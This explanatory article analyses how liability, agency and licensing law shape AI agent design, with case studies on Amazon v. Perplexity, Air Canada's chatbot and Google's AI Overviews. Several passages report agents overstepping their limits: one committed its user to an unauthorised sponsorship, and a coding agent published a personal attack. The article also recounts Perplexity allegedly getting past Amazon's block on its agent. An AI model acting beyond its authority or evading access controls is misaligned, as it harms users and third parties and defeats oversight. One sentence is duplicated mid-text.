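# How liability, agency and licensing law steers companies toward tool-like or agent-like AI

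## How the law treats software that advises and software that acts

Liability law, agency law and professional licensing affect how companies turn artificial intelligence (AI) into products. Most of these products run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce new text on request. A company can build the same model into an email assistant that drafts a message and waits, or into one that writes the message and sends it. The first is a *tool-like system*, whose output has no effect until a person accepts it or carries it out. The second is an *agent-like system*, which takes the final step itself, often after many steps that no person has checked.

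Legal rules put different costs on software that advises and software that acts. If a message the software writes defames someone or commits a business to a bad contract, the loss may fall on the *developer* (the company that built the model or product), the *deployer* (the business that uses the product with customers, applicants or the public), the individual user, or the person harmed. A company that expects to bear less of the loss under one design has a reason to build that one, even if the other would do less harm. *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes agents as pulling AI "from content into conduct", and so into the bodies of law that govern action, including contract law and tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

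### Four design choices

Engineers place a product somewhere between tool and agent through at least four decisions, and the decisions can point different ways.

The most visible difference between software that advises and software that acts is who takes the last step. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares two requests. A user who asks for a draft email gets text and decides whether to send it, so the chain from request to harm is short and includes the user's own choice. When a user asks a system to book the cheapest flight to a conference, it may search several airlines, compare prices, pay by card and make the booking without further human input. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws the same distinction between "copilots" and "autopilots".

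How long the system runs between checks is a separate choice. Yao retells a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to sleep. By morning the agent had negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If the agent had been required to get approval before agreeing to any payment, it could still have contacted people in Davos on its own.

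Designers also choose how much to leave to the software. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, contrasts an instruction to open page A and press button B with a request to reschedule an afternoon's meetings around a dentist appointment. The broader the request, the more the outcome depends on a plan the user never saw. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. According to Yao, the operator had given the agent wide freedom to find bugs, respond to other programmers and blog, and had not read the post before the agent published it.

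The last choice is whose account and whose server the system acts through. An assistant may run in the browser on the user's computer or on a machine the provider operates, such as the "virtual computer" OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) describes how a federal appeals court relied on that difference in August 2026, when Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disputed who visits a website when an assistant shops. The account matters too. A customer who tells an airline's own booking agent to find a fare is dealing with the airline, whereas a coding assistant that updates a user's blog works under the user's name.

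A system can score high on one of these choices and low on another. Software that reads ten thousand documents overnight and drafts an insurance claim has run unchecked for hours, but it remains tool-like if a person must file the claim. A thermostat takes the last step itself but has almost no latitude. Yao therefore classifies stages of an interaction rather than whole products. Who takes the last step usually matters most for liability, because it determines whether a human choice comes between the software and the harm. The other choices largely determine whether that person could have caught the mistake. Someone who approves the result of two hundred unseen steps with one click is giving *nominal review*, an approval step that formally exists but seldom changes the outcome.

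### The older argument about tools and agents

The terms "tool" and "agent" come from a debate about the safety of very powerful AI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI, for ignoring the difference between the two. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that both kinds of program first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the result for a person to use or discard, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate calculating from executing, Karnofsky expected that even very capable AI could run in "tool mode", and thought this would be far safer.

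In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that tools would lose to agents on economic grounds. If a human check takes half the time of each trading decision, an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the trader's speed. As the software improves, its overseers also lose the skill to correct it and start introducing more mistakes than they catch. Gwern also argued that systems free to act learn better than systems that only answer. The essay lists legal regulation among several things that may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

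Companies did go on to sell agents; OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025. But Gwern's comparison covers speed, labour and accuracy, with little about who pays when the software makes a mistake. That depends on a few legal doctrines, most of them far older than computers.

### Negligence and defective products

Under negligence law, a person or company pays for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. American judges often explain reasonable care with a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

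B < P × L

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) treats liability rules as incentives. A company about to launch an AI agent may skip a further investment in safety if it expects to pay less in claims than the investment would cost.

The incentive weakens where victims cannot prove their case. Even carefully built systems make mistakes, so a victim may be unable to show that careless development caused the mistake that harmed them. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a court sets damages by multiplying the total harm by the probability that the carelessness caused it. Businesses that use AI can also be liable for negligence. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point to negligent selection, where a business picks an agent for a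 task without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision, where it fails to monitor the agent afterwards. A plaintiff has more grounds to claim negligent supervision when software acts alone for hours than when it only answers questions.

Product liability law covers makers and sellers of products with any of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a cracked brake disc in one car. The maker is strictly liable for this kind, which means it must pay no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction about a risk.

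According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, strict liability could apply to design defects for several decades, until the Third Restatement of Torts replaced it with a "risk-utility" test in 1998. (Restatements are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They aren't binding, but courts often follow them.) Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the product's dangers against the cost and drawbacks of a reasonable alternative design, which is close to a negligence test. State courts still differ, and Gabison and Xian describe design cases as falling under either approach.

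Most wrong outputs of an AI model come from its training, so courts would usually treat them as design defects. Herbosch regards this as a gap and proposes treating poor training data like a manufacturing flaw, with strict liability for the developer. Until courts adopt such a rule, a plaintiff generally has to name a better design. A confirmation step is the easiest one to propose against an agent-like system, because few plaintiffs can show how a developer should have retrained a model, but almost anyone can point out that the product should have asked before paying. A company that adds this step has a partial answer to the claim, even if users approve everything they see.

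Makers of tool-like systems face more disputes over warnings. If the maker tells a doctor plainly how often the product errs and the doctor relies on it anyway, much of the responsibility moves to the doctor. Herbosch defends that result, arguing that holding OpenAI responsible whenever a doctor treats a patient solely on a chatbot's analysis of symptoms would discourage companies from releasing useful but imperfect tools. But Herbosch also argues that a user's responsibility should grow with the user's ability to understand the risk. That limit matters for driverless cars, because few passengers can judge the software.

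Whether software is a "product" remains unsettled in much of American law. Gabison and Xian note that it resembles both goods and professional services, and that harm from a service normally leads to a negligence inquiry. They consider AI agents closer to services as the agents become more autonomous. Software companies have also relied on contracts in which customers accept the program "as is" and waive most claims. Hyperdimensional describes ways that protection has weakened, such as the rulings against Snap over a filter that displayed users' speed and figured in car crashes. Waivers also don't bind strangers whom the software injures, which matters more as software acts on the world.

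### Dividing the loss

When several parties are at fault for one harm, a judge or jury assigns each a percentage under *comparative fault*. If a patient suffers $100,000 in damage and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the doctor who approved a treatment and 30% on the company whose software suggested it, the company's share is $30,000. Courts divide fault between drivers and carmakers in the same way when a car using a driver-assistance system crashes. Some states add joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from one defendant and leaves that defendant to recover the rest from the others. In those states, the software company could have to bear the full $100,000 if the doctor has no money.

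Comparative fault gives a company a financial reason to keep a person in the last step, because a court can assign a percentage of the fault to the person who approved the action but not to the software. California's AB 316 sharpens this contrast by barring a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Yao observes that the statute leaves open how courts should allocate responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design. A company in California may therefore still gain a good deal by arguing that the customer approved the action.

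*Vicarious liability* makes one party pay for another's wrong even when the first party is not at fault. Under section 2.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, employers are liable for torts that their employees commit within the scope of their employment. An employer is therefore liable if a delivery driver hits a cyclist on the route, but not if the driver had left it on a private "frolic". Employers are usually not liable for the torts of independent contractors, whom courts distinguish from employees by reading the contract and asking how much control the hiring party exercised. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains this pattern in terms of costs and benefits, arguing that those who choose to act through others should not escape the consequences of that choice.

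### Authority

Dalley's principle covers contracts as well as accidents. A *legal agent* is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. The agent's authorised acts bind the principal as if the principal had done them. An "AI agent" is not necessarily a legal agent, though the shared word has caused a good deal of confusion.

Authority comes in two main forms. The first, *actual authority*, exists when an agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. Because no instruction covers everything, actual authority extends to reasonable choices about how to do the task. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who is told at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant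 picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. Because the task was urgent and the employer gave no further direction, that choice was probably within the assistant's authority, and the employer must pay.

*Apparent authority* protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, illustrates its limits with a sale of scrap railcars. A man emailed the railway company CSX from an address at the domain of a firm named Recovery Express, took the cars away and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The firm had given him the address, but an address alone was not enough reason to believe he had the power to buy railcars; otherwise, the court remarked, the night watchman could commit a company to the same contracts as its president. In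 a 1917 case, by contrast, Thomas Edison's recording company had told its agent to promise singers payment only out of the revenue from each recital. The agent hired them on the unconditional terms usual in the music business, and the company had to honour those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect an unusual restriction.

### Why a program is an instrument and not a legal agent

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the rules of agency law do not apply directly to an AI agent that books flights or signs contracts. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal assents to the arrangement and the agent consents to act under the principal's control. Under section 1.04(5) and its comment e, which Wu quotes, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because a program has no legal capacity to hold rights or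 incur obligations.

DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter and principal drafter, explains that corporations and governments can be principals and agents because they can own property and owe obligations. A program can do neither, so it is an object through which a person deals with others, like a typewriter, calculator or fax machine. American legislation on electronic contracts takes the same position. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, calls programs that act without human review "electronic agents", but its official commentary describes such a program as a machine and the tool of the person who uses it.

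Desai and Riedl add a policy reason. Agency law controls agents largely through the threat that they may owe damages or lose their pay if they exceed their authority, and software fears neither. Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, for instance by having a shop's systems check what a buying agent is allowed to do before accepting its order. Writers elsewhere reach similar conclusions about liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts applying India's codified agency law to treat an AI system as the deployer's instrument, because the deployer configured it, gave it credentials and held it out to the public.

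This classification is harsher on the user than agency would be. If Heyneman had sent a human assistant to Davos who agreed to the sponsorship against instructions, he could have replied that the assistant had no actual authority. The organisers would then have needed to show that Heyneman's own conduct made them reasonably believe otherwise. This is a principal's main defence, and it is unavailable for a machine, which has no authority to exceed. DeMott states that agency law treats a malfunctioning program like any other faulty equipment, not like an employee on a frolic, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction. Heyneman might still have argued mistake under contract law.

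Yao would revive that defence in another form. If a system changes its own intermediate goals without confirming them with the user, Yao proposes that courts treat the episode as a frolic and apply product liability, so that the developer bears more of the loss. Courts would use the interaction log to find where the departure began. The proposal is hard to reconcile with comment e, as are proposals to extend employer liability to software. But unlike a fax machine, an AI agent can choose whom to call, and the proposal accounts for that difference.

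The word "instrument" also leaves open whose instrument the program is. Unlike a typewriter, which has one user at a time, an AI agent takes instructions from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the business that built a product with it and the person who typed the request. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that this makes undivided loyalty to any one of them impossible, and concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service. Wu takes the compatible view that code cannot hold or exceed authority but the provider behind it can, so a court should ask whether the provider was acting for the user or for itself.

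Tool-like systems avoid most of this. When someone asks ChatGPT to research the cheapest flights and then buys a ticket, no agency relationship arises, according to *Agents Aren't Agents*, because the software has done nothing that affects a third party. The purchase is the user's own act. A provider that wants to keep out of its customers' contracts therefore has a reason to stop at recommendations.

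### Licences and regulatory thresholds

Under licensing law, states reserve certain acts, such as prescribing drugs or advising a client on a lawsuit, for people who hold a licence. They can punish anyone else who performs those acts, even if no one is harmed. Licence holders owe clients some duties that no contract can waive, and a board can take away their licences. As *Agents Aren't Agents* notes, most AI services lack that outside discipline, and software has no licence that a board could revoke.

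A tool-like product fits within licensing rules if a licensed professional adopts its output, because the professional is then responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York found that lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers when they filed a brief containing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. If a product treats patients or advises clients directly, no professional is responsible for its output, and its provider may be accused of practising without a licence.

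Other rules set a *regulatory threshold*, the point at which a statute begins to cover a system, and many place it where a human stops making the decision. Legislators have begun to define agents specifically. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bill from US senator Mark Warner covers consumer AI programs that work through a task by themselves, choosing the steps and calling on other software as needed, and excludes programs that only answer a single prompt. Such a definition combines several of the design choices above, so a company that wants to stay outside it can change whichever one costs least to change.

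### What each design costs the company

The doctrines can be put into one sum. For each task that a system performs:

company's cost = review cost + (error rate × loss per error × company's share of the loss) + regulatory cost

This example uses invented figures and assumes that each error causes a $1,000 loss and that there is no regulatory cost. Under full automation, the system errs in 1% of tasks and the company bears the whole loss. Careful review by a person costs $4 a task and cuts errors to 0.2%, and the company bears 30% of the remaining loss. Nominal review costs $0.50 a task and prevents no errors, but the company still bears only 30% of the loss because someone approved the action.

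| Design (invented figures) | Review cost | Error rate | Expected loss | Company's share | Company pays | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | $0 | 1% | $10.00 | 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Careful review | $4.00 | 0.2% | $2.00 | 30% | $4.60 | $6.00 |
| Nominal review | $0.50 | 1% | $10.00 | 30% | $3.50 | $10.50 |

The company picks nominal review, which is the worst design overall because it makes all the errors of full automation and adds 50 cents a task for a check that catches nothing. The company saves $6.50 a task compared with full automation only because nominal review shifts $7 of expected loss to other people. This is *loss shifting*, in which a company lowers its own share of the damages without lowering the harm.

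Negligence law alone does not solve the problem. Going from nominal to careful review costs another $3.50 and prevents $8 of expected loss, so a company that stops at nominal review is negligent under the Learned Hand test. But if the jury also blames the person who clicked "approve", the company still pays only its percentage of the damages.

Much depends on who employs the reviewer. If the reviewer is the company's own employee, vicarious liability makes the company responsible for the reviewer's share of the loss. The company then pays $10.50 for nominal review, $10 for full automation and $6 for careful review, so careful review is both its cheapest choice and the best one for everyone. The company can shift losses only to an outside reviewer, such as a customer, an independent professional or another business, whose time it pays for through a fee or a lower price. Joint and several liability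 can have the same corrective effect as vicarious liability when the outsider cannot pay, and so can a court that considers the quality of the review. If the company's share under careful review stays at 30%, careful review becomes its cheapest design once courts assign the company more than 41% of the loss under nominal review.

Better software does not quickly remove the incentive either. If the error rate is *e* and nominal review still shifts 70% of the loss, full automation costs the company $1,000 × *e*, and nominal review costs it $0.50 + $300 × *e*. Full automation is cheaper only if $700 × *e* is less than $0.50, which means an error rate below about 0.07%, or one error in 1,400 tasks.

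When everyone's costs are counted, the switch to full automation should come much sooner. If careful review always catches four errors in five, its total cost is $4 + $200 × *e*, and full automation costs less once the error rate falls below 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 0.07%, letting the software act alone would be cheapest overall, but the company would still pay people to approve what they do not read. A regulatory cost that applies only to full automation widens the gap between these two thresholds. At 50 cents a task or more, it would make nominal review cheaper for the company than full automation at any error rate.

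This calculation leaves out reputation, lost customers and speed, which Gwern expected to decide the matter. Speed would have to be worth a lot to change the company's choice in the first example. At a 1% error rate, full automation would need to bring in $6.50 more per task than nominal review, and a two-second review causes very little delay.

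## Amazon v. Perplexity: who visits a website when an AI assistant shops

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Comet works much like Google Chrome and runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks, the Assistant can log in to an Amazon account, look through products and start a purchase. These abilities make it agent-like, although judges have since called it a tool. The courts had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer is the visitor when the Assistant opens a page in Amazon's store.

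### From Perplexity's accounts to the customer's

Comet was Perplexity's second attempt at shopping on Amazon. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to the complaint as reported by Retail Insight Network. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) wrote that this caused problems with returns, for example, because customers had to send products back through an account that Perplexity ran. Amazon also wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

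With Comet, Perplexity's assistant began shopping through customers' own accounts. Amazon says it noticed in August 2025 and objected. According to Amazon's allegations, reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it.

Perplexity also declined to label the Assistant's visits. A browser normally sends each website a "user-agent string", a short text identifying the software. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that a string naming the Assistant would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass is still a trespass if it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

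### Access and authorisation

Amazon sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and a similar California statute. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) lists what Amazon had to prove: that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, and obtained information, and that the losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

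Earlier disputes under the CFAA were mostly about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may open a file do not break this law by opening it for an improper purpose. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from public web pages is not access "without authorization". But Amazon's customer accounts are password-protected, and the leading case on such accounts was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform can shut out another company even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. A company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is acting without authorisation.

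Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco extended that rule to AI agents on 9 March 2026. She thought the question close but found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity. Whether the customers had given permission made no difference, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case, barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order a week later, before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

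Under Judge Chesney's reading, a developer would have gained little by running its agent on the customer's machine, because the store's refusal to allow access would have been decisive wherever the software ran.

### How the Assistant shops

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Much of the case, he said, "turns on the proper analogy". Stockopedia carried a report of the hearing, at which another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. (The CFAA's intent requirement becomes a harder problem when no user asked for the act at all.)

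Perplexity's reply to the key analogy was technical: none of its computers had ever connected to Amazon's. The process that the judges examined, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to find.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
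3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction for the next operation on the page.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if the operation requires a new page.

Amazon pointed to the fourth step. Perplexity's servers were hardly passive, it argued, when they were directing the Assistant around password-protected pages.

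### The decision of 4 August 2026

A unanimous three-judge panel vacated the injunction against Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith wrote that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser does. The panel also found that Perplexity does not access those servers by using the Assistant as its tool. The Supreme Court had described access in *Van Buren* as entering a computer system, and the panel did not think that receiving screenshots and returning instructions amounted to entry. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

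The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers individuals and companies. The panel wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Agency law likewise treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The Assistant can be a tool under the CFAA even when it clicks through a store by itself and no person takes the last step.

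But calling the Assistant a tool means only that the Assistant itself cannot be the "whoever" that enters a computer. Perplexity still could be, because people and companies can enter computers by using tools. The user sets the Assistant's task and Perplexity chooses its clicks, so both direct it. The deciding factor seems to have been that the browser contacting Amazon belongs to the user. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, considers this result right both technically and legally, because users operate the tool.

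The reasoning fits the California statute less well. The statute defines access to include "causing input to" a computer, and covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. A server that picks the next click on an Amazon page arguably causes input to Amazon's computers. The panel acknowledged that the state definition is broader, but held that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user. In McCarthy's account, the court largely repeated its CFAA reasoning here, which gives the extra words in the state law little effect.

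n McCarthy's account, the court largely repeated its CFAA reasoning here, which leaves the extra words of the state law with little to do.

A stronger argument for the panel was the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in this civil suit because the CFAA means the same thing in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA by accessing Amazon's computers, its customers might be criminally liable for helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with an AI browser.

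Amazon also had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The panel found that Amazon had limited evidence of security risks. It also found Amazon's complaint about a worse shopping experience abstract, because customers who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant for it. The panel made these findings on an early record, and the case went back to the district court for further proceedings.

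### Two precedents and an untested design

*Power Ventures* was the obvious precedent against this result, but the panel distinguished it because that opinion dealt mostly with authorisation. The earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures, which caused messages to be sent on Facebook, had accessed Facebook's servers. Perplexity contested the point of access, and once the panel agreed that Perplexity had accessed nothing, Amazon's refusal of permission no longer mattered under the CFAA.

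The other precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), was closer to Perplexity's position. A district court found that BrandTotal's browser extension, which collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, did not access Facebook's servers. The Ninth Circuit recognised that the Assistant does more than collect data passively. But as Ropes & Gray read the opinion, the decisive similarity was that neither BrandTotal's nor Perplexity's own servers communicated with the websites.

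A developer can also run the browser on its own servers and log in from there with the customer's password. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses its own "virtual computer", works similarly. The customer might notice no difference, but the machine contacting the store would belong to the developer.

| Design | Whose account | Which computer contacts the site | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
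| Power Ventures | User's | The company's, as the court assumed | Company liable after a cease-and-desist letter |
| BrandTotal's extension | User's | User's | No access by the company |
| Comet's Assistant | User's | User's | User accesses the site; company probably not liable |
| Agent on the developer's servers | User's | Developer's | Undecided for AI agents |

The panel's first question would have the opposite answer for the last design, because the developer would be communicating directly with the store. *Power Ventures* suggests that a cease-and-desist letter would then be enough to make further visits unlawful. The developer could still argue that the customer, who asked for the purchase, is the one using the remote browser. WSGR Data Advisor concludes that companies should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

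Where the agent runs may not remain the whole test. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls two older disputes that don't fit that test well. In the *Cablevision* case, a company recorded television programmes for its customers on a remote service, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), as Goldman understands the murky facts, ticket brokers operated the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through internet addresses associated with it, and Ticketmaster won. *Cablevision* would help a developer that hosts its agent, while *Ticketmaster* could hurt one that keeps the agent on the user's machine but does too much to assist it. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what providers do, and thinks a provider may become the legally relevant actor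 once it crosses a line that is "undefined and currently invisible".

The panel limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the Assistant's interactions with Amazon on the record before it. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions.

### What moves to the user

For now, the ruling gives developers a reason to have their agents act through the customer's device and account, and a weaker reason to limit the agents' autonomy. The panel relied mainly on which computer contacted Amazon, and it did not decide whether the law treats an Assistant that never checks with the user before a purchase the same as one that always does. According to Ropes & Gray, the court left open whether greater autonomy might amount to "access", so a developer whose agent acts with less direction from the user takes some legal risk even if the user's browser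 makes the connection. A product that only recommends items and leaves the visit to the customer avoids that question, but its legal advantage over a browser agent is smaller after August 2026 than it was under Judge Chesney's order.

The panel's reasoning makes the user the visitor, which exposes the user to legal risk. In a footnote, the panel said that Amazon remains free to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users", so a customer who sends an agent where the terms forbid it may be in breach of contract. Such claims can be expensive. After hiQ won its CFAA appeal, a district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a consent judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Amazon is unlikely to pursue ordinary shoppers for sums like that, but it could close their accounts. Goldman also asks whether Amazon might bring hacking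 claims against users. The panel's remarks on lenity suggest that it would resist such claims, although under its reasoning the users are the only people who accessed anything.

The account holder also has to deal with mistakes. With Buy with Pro, Perplexity managed the account and would have had to deal with Amazon over a wrong order. With Comet, the order appears in the customer's name, and contract law decides whether the customer is bound by it. The customer may also struggle to show what went wrong because, as HaystackID points out, the records can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. For example, the instruction that caused a wrong click may be on Perplexity's servers.

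It is hard to say whether the user-side design is safer. The user can watch the browser and stop it, and an agent that depends on a laptop will usually stop when the laptop is shut, which limits how long it runs unchecked. But a misdirected agent can do more damage in a browser already signed in to someone's email and bank than it could with a separate account for one shop. The model makes the same errors under either design. To the extent that the user-side design only moves the resulting claims from Perplexity to its customers, it shifts losses without reducing them.

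### Amazon's objections and the case since August

Amazon's strongest complaint concerns disclosure. It wants shopping agents to operate openly and to respect a store's decision not to take part, and it compares them with food-delivery apps, which place orders with restaurants on customers' behalf. Labeling an agent accurately is very easy and would be useful for safety. For example, Desai and Riedl propose that a shop check a buying agent's authority before accepting its order, which the shop could do only if it knew it was dealing with an agent. But Amazon would have used the label to block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to leave it off. Because the August ruling treats the customer as the visitor, the CFAA gives Perplexity little reason to add it.

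On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. In its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), Amazon argued that the panel had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". On 10 September the court denied the request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

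Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the judges. The panel relied on a description of what those servers do, so if the district court finds that they contacted Amazon directly, the main ground for distinguishing *Power Ventures* would disappear.

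Amazon has meanwhile turned to contract terms and technical blocks. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that whatever users share goes into secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing passwords. Constantin says both of Amazon's September moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

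## Air Canada, Google and contracts made by software: when a company is bound by its system's words

Contract law and the law on false statements determine who has to honour an order that Comet's Assistant places by mistake, or a promise that a shop's own chatbot makes to a customer. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on the Assistant did not settle either question. One much-cited answer comes from a small claim over an airline refund.

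### A refund promised by a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ruled on advice from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt consulted it on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. According to the chatbot's reply, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, where the policy ruled out reductions after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives conceded by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

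The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is just part of the company's website. (Later accounts often quote the "separate legal entity" phrase as the airline's own, but it is Rivers's summary.)

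Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The chatbot was tool-like in that it only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the tickets. But unlike a doctor who relies on diagnostic software, a passenger has neither the training nor the duty to check that advice, so Air Canada gained nothing from a design that left the last step to Moffatt.

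Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. As Business Law Today points out, the ruling is not a court decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never submitted. The legal standard was negligence, so a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot properly would have a defence that Air Canada did not try.

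### Google's summaries and the readers who could have checked

The Munich Regional Court I (2026) went further on 28 May, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine writes alongside its links. In January 2026, a search for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and the word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. The overviews also stated that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and billed them after phone calls that never took place. Google's system had apparently confused the publisher with other firms. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention Verlagshaus24.

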